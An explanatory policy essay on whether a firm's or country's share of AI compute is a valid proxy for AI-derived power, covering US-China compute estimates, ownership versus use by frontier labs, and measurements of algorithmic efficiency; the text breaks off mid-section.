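# Whether Share of Compute Is a Valid Proxy for Power Derived from AI

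## Why is share of compute used as a measure of AI power?

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts who want to know which firms or countries will gain power from AI often compare their compute shares. An actor's compute share is its compute divided by a stated total, such as all the AI compute in the world. The share serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. oiip's *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis from an Austrian institute for international affairs, states that compute capacity and access to data are replacing population and military size as measures of power.

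One workable definition of power is the ability to get outcomes that others would resist. A firm with power can impose terms that its customers dislike. A state with power can deter an enemy or press its rules on other governments, and a group within a state, such as a ruling party, an army, or the heads of a few companies, can prevail over its fellow citizens. The same chips may count toward the holdings of several actors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that much of the compute behind Anthropic's AI model Claude is on a campus in Indiana that belongs to Amazon. Anthropic uses those chips, Amazon owns them, and the United States can regulate both companies.

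### Chips, operations and uses

Vipra and Myers West's *Computational Power and AI* distinguishes three meanings of "compute": the number of calculations a task takes, the hardware alone, and the whole stack of chips, software, cabling and cooling that lets thousands of chips work together. The unit for calculations is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Speed is measured in FLOP per second.

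Nvidia's H100, a data center chip, performs close to 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. A hundred thousand H100s running at 35 percent of peak for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Because companies own chips of many kinds and ages, analysts usually convert them into H100 equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total speed.

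Developers use compute for training, inference and research. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its data well. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to take a step in a task. Developers also use compute to work out what to train, through trial runs, synthetic data and models they never release.

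The final training runs behind released models account for a small share of AI developers' compute, although public discussion focuses on training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. Final runs may account for a larger share of the operations performed than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than big training runs do. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the 2024 pattern held, final training runs accounted for roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute. Two developers with equal compute may divide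 it very differently and get different results from it.

A share also differs from a ratio, which is one actor's compute divided by a rival's. If there are only two actors, a 90 percent share always means a ratio of 9 to 1. With more actors, one number can change while the other stays the same. Suppose one country has 75 percent of the world's compute and its rival has 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1. If the other countries then buy as many chips as the whole world already has, the leader's share falls to about 38 percent, but it still has five times as much compute as its rival. The ratio is the more natural measure for a contest between two countries, while the share suits questions about a market or about how much of the world's supply one actor could withhold.

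### From chips to influence

Using share of compute to measure power assumes that compute yields capability, capability yields useful work, and useful work yields influence. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes all three assumptions, reasoning from a nine-to-one American advantage in compute to faster research, more AI workers, and economic and military strength.

The link from compute to capability has the most evidence behind it. Researchers have found "scaling laws", in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developers increase compute, data and model size. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Chips' performance per dollar doubled only about every two years over that period, which accounts for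 a factor of 100 at most. Most of the rest came from spending more, and companies would probably not have kept spending if it hadn't worked. Access to compute also mattered. The first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had a lot of compute or had large grants from someone who did.

Compute also helps after training. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents' measured capability changes when evaluators raise the limit on how much compute the agents can use on a task.

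Compute does not always predict what a model can do. Scaling laws predict error on the training objective better than success at any particular task. A small, specialized model can also matter a great deal while adding little to its developer's share of compute. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, which surpassed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

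Running a model takes compute, just as training it does. Every running copy occupies chips, so an actor with more chips can run more copies or let each copy work longer on a problem. The same hardware can be used for both training and running models, which is one of the better reasons to take the proxy seriously. But the amount of work a model does can be a poor guide to that work's importance. Sastry and colleagues warn that some uses of a model have far more impact than others. They also note that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it on their own chips instead of the developer's.

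Compute can also bring influence. Vipra and Myers West describe how this already happens among firms. Because chips are scarce, start-ups must get computing credits from the large cloud companies or sign contracts with them, which increases those companies' market power. For states, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Compute Coalition*, expect countries that fail to adopt AI at scale to lose economic output and geopolitical leverage. They also argue that advanced AI could reduce authoritarian rulers' historical dependence on skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and on effective armies, which may become rival centers of power. Heim and colleagues add that companies with large concentrations of compute might try to capture their regulators, and that officials who control compute might abuse their position.

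These are all plausible accounts of how AI could lead to influence, but none of them measures how much influence a given amount of compute gives its holder. That is the least supported step in the argument that chips lead to power.

### Why compute and not something else

AI has other inputs. A common list, the "AI triad", consists of data, algorithms and compute, with human talent needed for all three. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute stands out as the input that governments can most feasibly govern, because of four properties:

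- It is detectable: large-scale AI requires thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw a great deal of power.
- It is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep other people off it, whereas a published algorithm spreads at almost no cost.
- It is quantifiable: people can count chips and compare their speed, memory and bandwidth.
- It has a concentrated supply chain: one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

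Compute scored high on all four properties, while data, algorithms and talent didn't score high on any. Data and algorithms, for instance, both scored badly on detectability because they have no physical form that an outsider could spot.

This argument is about governing AI, and not all of it carries over to measuring power. Detectability and quantifiability make compute easy to measure, but they don't show that it is the right thing to measure. Talent, for example, is hard to quantify but might still decide who gains the most power. Excludability bears on power more directly, since a chip that one actor is using is unavailable to its rivals. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, an especially compute-intensive kind of AI, biases them toward finding compute important. They defend this focus on the ground that deep learning is the predominant kind of AI, which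 is still true.

One proposal is to use public information about compute to estimate what firms and states can do with AI, now and in the future. Its proponents call the method coarse. Satellite images can reveal a large data center, but most large data centers house ordinary servers rather than AI supercomputers, and a determined government could build underground.

Regulators also encouraged the use of compute as a measure. In October 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that such thresholds were the most suitable way then available to identify general-purpose models for closer scrutiny, because training compute correlates with capability and risk. These thresholds select models for further checks, whereas a country's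 share of compute is usually taken as a measure of its AI power without any further check.

### Compute as a strategic resource

More recent policy papers make a bolder case. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, published in 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, likens compute to oil and to steel production capacity. Compute is valuable enough that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on it as on salaries. A few countries hold most of it, and governments can control who gets it, though imperfectly, as American export controls on chips for China show. It is also so scarce that a flagship Nvidia chip cost three times as much, after inflation, as one did five years before. The paper's historical parallel is the Second World War, in which oil gave the Allies a major advantage over Germany and, after the American embargo of 1941, over Japan.

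AI keeps getting cheaper to build, which is the obvious objection to measuring power by share of compute. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-4's performance with a model that cost about a tenth as much to train. IAPS replies that developers use such savings to train bigger models and serve more users, so demand for compute goes up. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution had argued that a chip shortage can even help Chinese companies by forcing them to invent efficient methods. IAPS agrees that the shortage has pushed some of them to do this, but argues that if having fewer chips were an advantage overall, countries would tax chip imports and companies would sell off their chips.

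That is a good reason to think compute still matters, but it doesn't quite establish that shares of compute track shares of power. Competitors may all want more compute, at any price, even if another input determines which of them comes out ahead.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues give different reasons for the focus on compute. A country can acquire it faster than it can train a generation of researchers, and a data center starts producing value the day it comes online. The government that hosts one can tax it, inspect it and set conditions on its use. A military that runs its models at home does not have to worry that a foreign provider will cut it off in a crisis. They acknowledge that a Microsoft data center in Kenya would still be largely a foreign operation, and that Kenya would not automatically control the models inside it.

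One argument that compute is a source of power is based on a comparison with OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters. On this argument, a country with even a single-digit share of the world's AI compute could have leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. But this gives less support to using compute share as the measure of power, because the leverage would depend on whether the threat is believable. A country with 5 percent that can make such a threat might have more leverage than one with 10 percent that can't.

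### What a valid proxy has to do

Four tests separate a valid proxy from a merely convenient one.

A valid proxy ranks actors correctly, at least where the gaps are large. Compute share could meet this modest standard without showing how large the gaps in power are. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), credits the United States with roughly seven times China's compute and with models six to nine months ahead. Both figures put America first, but neither can be calculated from the other. The ranking may be wrong if a country's chips are scattered across projects. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* holds that AI prowess depends on the compute in a single project, so a country with a smaller total could catch up or take the lead by pooling its chips better.

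A valid proxy for power should also change when power changes. Theft is a hard case for share of compute, because a spy who copies a model's weights transfers a capability that may have cost billions of dollars, yet no chip changes owner. Share of compute can also change before power does, when chips are bought before anyone can use them. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running.

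A measure of AI power should give similar results whether compute is counted by ownership or by use. OpenAI owns very little hardware, so it would rank near the bottom of the leading developers by ownership. By use, it ranks narrowly first, with a median estimate of 1.74 million H100 equivalents against 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, whose parent company owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. The margins of error overlap, so the order by use is uncertain.

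A proxy also has to remain accurate once people target it. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Export controls limit how many chips Chinese companies can get, and some of those companies have responded by getting more out of each chip, which changes how much AI power a given share of compute provides. Rules based on compute can also become less effective without anyone trying to evade them. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training (the first and longest stage of building a model) took 90 to 99 percent of training compute and was a reasonable guide to capability, according to Epoch AI. Developers now rely heavily on later stages of training and on synthetic data, which regulators' formulas often leave out. An even easier way for a government to raise its score is to buy chips and leave them idle.

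## How large are the shares, and what do they count?

In the newest comparison of American and Chinese AI compute, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026), Pilz and Khan estimate that the top five US developers have, on average, about 10 times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers. Their 80 percent interval runs from 6 to 18 times.

The ratio also depends on how one counts compute. It is 11 if each data center counts toward the country where it stands, but 8.1 if compute counts toward the user's home country, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. It is 6.2 if one compares chips by memory bandwidth, the speed at which they move data in and out of memory, instead of by arithmetic speed. Bandwidth matters most for running models, because a chip generating text must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory and is often idle while they load.

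Other publicly cited counts fall within the same range, including Parrack's nine to one and Dan Wang's seven to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has been installed in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. This is also a count by location, but it differs from Pilz and Khan's count by location, 11 to one, by more than that count differs from their count by user.

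AI Futures Project raised the worry that China could catch up by pooling its chips, and comparing developers helps assess it. If the average American developer in the top five has 10 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, then all five Chinese developers together have half as much as one average American developer, so pooling their chips would not close the gap. Pooling every AI chip available to China might, at least in theory, because the national total is probably larger than what any single American developer was using at the end of 2025.

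### China's share

Estimates of China's share of world compute run from about 5 to about 14 percent, largely because they include different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and their share had been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

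Smuggling alone may have increased China's compute by half. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is inferred from estimates of undetected smuggling. At the median, smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, which implies that China has about 2 million H100e in total, or a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide. Counting the smuggled chips doesn't change the world total, because the manufacturers had already recorded them as sold.

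ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely through the cloud. It estimates 2.8 million H100e, or 14 percent of the same world total. Its 90 percent range is 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9 to 24 percent.

The right figure depends on the question. A chip rented abroad can train a Chinese model as well as a chip in Shanghai can, but its owner or the owner's government can end the rental. Rented chips therefore belong in an estimate of what Chinese developers can build this year, but not in an estimate of what they could still build during a confrontation with the United States. Smuggled chips belong in both estimates, though their owners may have trouble getting them repaired.

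None of this changes which country is ahead. Even if China had 4.8 million H100e, ChinaTalk's upper figure, the 72 percent of world compute located in the United States would be about three times as much. The proxy is therefore good for telling whether the US or China has more, but much worse for telling how much more. Reasonable ways of counting give ratios that differ by nearly a factor of two, even before accounting for the error in each count.

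### What an H100 equivalent leaves out

Almost all these figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the conversion uses each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, twice its speed at 16 bits. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

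Using one number for every kind of work is a problem because the relative performance of chips depends on the task. The think tank IFP found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the older H200 were close to equal for many kinds of inference, but that Blackwell had up to a fivefold advantage in the inference that suits it best. In training the advantage was 1.5 times, so a Chinese developer limited to the older generation could build an equally capable training cluster for about 50 percent more money. IFP expected Blackwell's advantage to grow if developers learned to use its low-precision features.

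Growth rates also depend on the unit. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are better at running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests, so whoever holds the newest chips has a larger share of the world's agent capacity than of its raw compute. Counting agent capacity therefore probably raises the US share relative to China's, whereas Pilz and Khan's count by memory bandwidth, which is also an attempt to measure inference better, lowers it.

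Chinese-made chips are also hard to compare with Nvidia's. Epoch AI found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China as measured by rated speed, which may not reflect real performance. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman observed that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia chips, although Chinese hardware was closing the gap in computing power and data transfer. If the best Chinese developers prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them, Huawei chips rated as equal to one H100 are probably worth less to them than an actual H100.

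### Owners, renters and users

The hyperscalers, which run the biggest fleets of data centers, own the most compute of any companies. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips it designed itself. The ownership data have gaps, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of compute to "other" customers it doesn't track individually.

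The developers of the best-known models have quite different shares of compute depending on whether one counts the chips they own or the chips they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100e. The figures for Google's and Meta's holdings include chips that were not yet running.

| Developer | Owned by the developer or its parent | Used by the developer | 90% interval for use |
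|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

Owning chips and using them give a company different kinds of power. A developer needs to use chips to train its next model. An owner can decide who uses them, at what price, and whether to renew the contract. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone holds about 280,000 H100e. SpaceX then signed a deal to rent 110,000 chips to Google, which has more AI chips than any other company, for $920 million a month starting in October. The deals transferred the use of a large block of compute from one AI developer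 to two of its competitors, but did not change who owned it.

Estimates of use are also much less certain than estimates of ownership. Google doesn't publish how much compute DeepMind gets, so Epoch AI estimates it from the 5 million H100e that Google owns, assuming that about 69 percent were running. Google's chief financial officer has said that around half of the company's AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind and its models take 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall, which comes to 1.58 million H100e. The 35 and 57 percent figures involve what Epoch AI calls "significant guesswork". DeepMind's true share of Google's compute could be a third or two thirds, and at the higher figure it would have been well ahead of OpenAI.

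Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's also depends on the unit, even though both companies rent nearly all of it. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42 percent of what OpenAI spent. At the end of the year it had about 74 percent of OpenAI's data center power, and Epoch AI's conversion to chips gives 68 percent. The spending figure may be lower because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. The figure for Anthropic's power comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which isn't a neutral source.

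Some compute is hard to assign to a single company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that might amount to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI can't redirect those chips to research, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue from them. Epoch AI tries to exclude these chips, but it includes the comparable chips that run Anthropic's models on other companies' clouds, perhaps a tenth of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them.

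OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were about 9 percent of the 20 million H100e of AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If only 12 million of those were running, OpenAI had nearly 15 percent of the compute in operation. On the same assumption, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had 18 percent of the compute sold and just under 30 percent of what was running. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers in the table together probably had less than half of the world's operational compute.

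### What the chips are doing

Much of the rest is used for work that few people have in mind when they talk about AI power. The clearest example is Meta, which chooses the posts and advertisements people see using large neural networks that have the same kind of architecture as chatbots and run on the same chips. Outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that these recommender systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's AI chips. Meta doesn't publish the split, and Epoch AI estimates that anywhere from a third to four fifths went to Meta's frontier lab. Smaller developers, image and video generators, robotics and biology also use some of the world's compute.

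Recommender systems give Meta a kind of power. They support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year and influence what billions of people read. But this power has little to do with who builds the most capable general-purpose models. Meta could move the chips to its frontier lab, and it shifted its priorities in that direction during 2025, but moving them would mean giving up advertising revenue. A total that includes those chips measures what Meta could put into frontier AI, which may be far more than it puts in now.

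Frontier developers face a similar choice between using compute for research and using it to serve customers. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Half went to research and development, and Epoch AI equates that roughly $8 billion to some 900,000 H100e. The other half paid for inference, which served about a billion users. Inference brings in revenue and puts the model to use now, while research compute leads to better models later.

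This split can change the ranking again. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. If that share was two thirds and Anthropic divided its chips the same way, it had about 790,000 H100e for research, close to OpenAI's 900,000, even though OpenAI had nearly 50% more compute in total. DeepMind may have had more research compute than either. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's reported expenses for shared AI research that DeepMind used roughly a million H100e for R&D, but it considers this weak evidence.

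These company figures are also about a year old, and the market changes quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year. Even small differences in growth can soon change companies' shares. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies that together held a fifth of the world's compute quadrupled their holdings every year while the world total tripled, they would hold two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five.

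Companies' compute shares depend more on how compute is counted than a valid proxy should. Research compute is the most useful measure for predicting who will train the best model next year, even though it is harder to estimate than ownership or total use. Ownership is a better guide to who could cut off a rival's access to compute.

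## How do better algorithms change what a unit of compute buys?

Counting chips treats an operation as worth the same whoever performs it. But developers train models by different methods, and a good method can reach the same result with a fraction of the operations. Researchers allow for this by multiplying raw compute by the efficiency of the method, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) does:

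E = A × C

Effective compute (E) is raw compute (C) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a fixed reference method (A). If a developer's method needs a third as many operations as the reference method, A is 3 and each operation counts as three.

To estimate A, researchers pick a score on some test, find how much compute each method needs to reach it, and divide the reference method's figure by the new method's. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) does this for two models from 2024. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.8 million, so DeepSeek's method was about 11 times as efficient. This estimate is rough because Meta's chips were better than DeepSeek's, the two companies trained on different data, and some people doubt the hours DeepSeek reported.

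An actor's share of effective compute is its algorithmic efficiency times its physical compute (A × C), divided by the sum of that product across all actors. If every actor has the same A, it cancels out. Suppose three actors have 60, 15 and 25 units of compute, and a published discovery makes all three six times as efficient. Their effective compute rises to 360, 90 and 150 units, but their shares are still 60, 15 and 25 percent. Rapid algorithmic progress is therefore not, by itself, an objection to using compute share as a proxy.

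Unequal gains in efficiency change each actor's share of effective compute. If only the second actor improves, and becomes four times as efficient as the others, its 15 units do the work of 60. It and the first actor then each have 41 percent of the effective total, even though the first still has four times as many chips.

An efficiency advantage overturns a ranking by compute only if it is larger than the opposing compute advantage. Pilz and Khan report an average tenfold compute gap between the top American and Chinese developers, so the developers with less compute would have to be ten times as efficient to close it. Efficiency differences that large may exist, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers' own technology accounts for differences of up to a factor of 61.

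### How fast methods improve

Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early measurement of how far better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to train a neural network. They retrained the successors to AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, and stopped each one as soon as it matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best successor needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much compute per pass. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, faster than hardware had improved under Moore's law.

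The measured gain of 44 depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30. The rate of improvement also varies by task. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years in machine translation.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates statistically how much methods have improved, since retraining hundreds of language models was impractical. It starts with a scaling law and assumes that each weight and each word of training text counts for more every year, by a constant percentage. It then finds the percentages that best fit 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. If a newer model matched an older one with fewer resources, this approach counts the difference as the result of better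 methods.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7-fold per year. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, but they warned that they had not seen a gain that large anywhere in their data. Raw compute grew roughly a millionfold over the same years, and they credited it with 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance. New algorithms and larger compute budgets tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. According to a later critique, this inflated the estimated gain from algorithms by about a factor of ten over the whole period.

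Both studies also measured performance on a narrow task, either classifying photographs or predicting text. Developers now compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so a 2023 model and a 2025 model may have no benchmark results in common.

### The Rosetta Stone scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Each model gets a capability M. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope s, and the expected score is

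score = σ(s × (M − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models get better.

They chose the numbers that best reproduced 1,324 actual scores. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models tested on both sets of benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version with continuously updated data as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

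The fit uses no information about dates or compute, yet capability turns out to rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. That makes it possible to calculate efficiency:

M = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the method. Estimating k requires models trained with the same method but different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three such families, all generations of Meta's Llama, and found an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to get the same increase in capability from compute alone, which is the source of the widely cited sixfold yearly gain.

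Because the scale is logarithmic, a sixfold gain shared by every developer adds about 0.3 points to each one's models and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The most capable models were improving by 0.55 points a year in total, so better methods accounted for a little over half of the improvement.

The figure of six depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from 12 models made by one company. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Allowing for statistical error, their estimates range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. When they estimated k from every model with known compute, the yearly gain fell to 2.7-fold, although that method probably attributes to compute some of the gain from better algorithms.

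The cost of running models gives a partial check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. It attributed about threefold a year to algorithms, after restricting the data to open models to limit the effect of competition on prices and removing the fall in hardware costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) found that the training and running figures agree. The true rate of algorithmic progress is probably at least a few-fold a year, but I would not trust any estimate to within a factor of two.

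Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for these gains, because much of the improvement may come from better training data. This matters for compute share because a company can keep a good dataset to itself, whereas a published algorithm soon reaches everyone.

### Catching up with old models

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis measures how quickly developers reproduce a capability that others have already reached.

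For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis fits a line through the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The training compute needed to reach a given score fell 57-fold a year by the weighted average of the slopes, and 16-fold by the median. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

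A critic replied that the result depended on two inefficient models, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Both had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weak methods, so almost any later model looked like a breakthrough. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored in the same range as Grok 3 about a week later with far less compute, though the field's algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Ho and colleagues had noticed the same problem in their Rosetta Stone data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a trend, that would be an efficiency gain of more than 200 million-fold a year.

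The objection was weaker than it sounded. When the author reran the analysis without either model, the average fell only from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the claim had been wrong, and thought threefold was too low for this kind of progress. But the critic's other complaint stands, because the slopes for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, far too wide a spread to support a precise average.

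Catching up is also easier than going first. A follower knows that the goal is achievable and can train its model on the output of the leader's model, so some of its apparent efficiency comes from the leader's compute. Many newer models also need less compute for training because they use more when they answer. A high catch-up rate is therefore weak evidence that followers use compute better than leaders do, and better evidence that no one keeps a particular capability to themselves for long.

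### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget yields better performance, so actors already ahead advance further. Tucker and colleagues had drawn the same distinction for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

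The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because hardware got cheaper and algorithms got better. But the companies with the largest budgets had the same improvements and could use them for something new.

Suppose a capability takes 60 units of effective compute, and efficiency rises sixfold a year for everyone. An actor with 60 units has the capability today. An actor with 15 units gets it in about nine months, when efficiency has quadrupled, and a hobbyist with a thousandth of the first actor's compute gets it in just under four years. When the second actor gets the capability, the first has 240 effective units, still four times as many.

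The disputed rates imply very different delays for an actor with less compute. If methods improve 2.7-fold a year, the rate from the 2024 study, an actor with a quarter of the leader's compute gets a capability about 17 months later. If they improve sixtyfold a year, the delay is four months. Compute share may predict who gets a capability first at any of these rates, but faster improvement gives the leader less time to use it before the smaller actor catches up.

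Better algorithms weaken compute share as a proxy more for some kinds of power than for others. Some capabilities are dangerous or valuable even when the actor that has them is no better at them than anyone else. *The Closing Window* considers a case in which a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and concludes that controlling compute would probably no longer work. In that case, a country's share of the world's chips would reveal little about who could cause such harm.

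In other contests, all that matters is being better than the opponent. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a trader with a tiny speed advantage can take most of the profit. In such contests, the compute-rich actor can keep winning even as everyone's models improve. It may also keep customers who have built their work around its products, even after it loses its technical lead.

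Once the leader reaches the ceiling on a task, efficiency gains only help the others catch up. For example, computers could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, and a thousand times more compute would add almost nothing.

The basic version of this model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets new methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions, and both changes favor the leaders, because they have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their discoveries secret.

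### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even a method that everyone knows may help some developers more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. All the changes they tested, including the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, together reduced it by about a factor of eight.

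The gap narrowed when they looked at larger scales. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 350-fold and the total gain from all sources was 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that total came from two changes whose value depends on scale: the transformer, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

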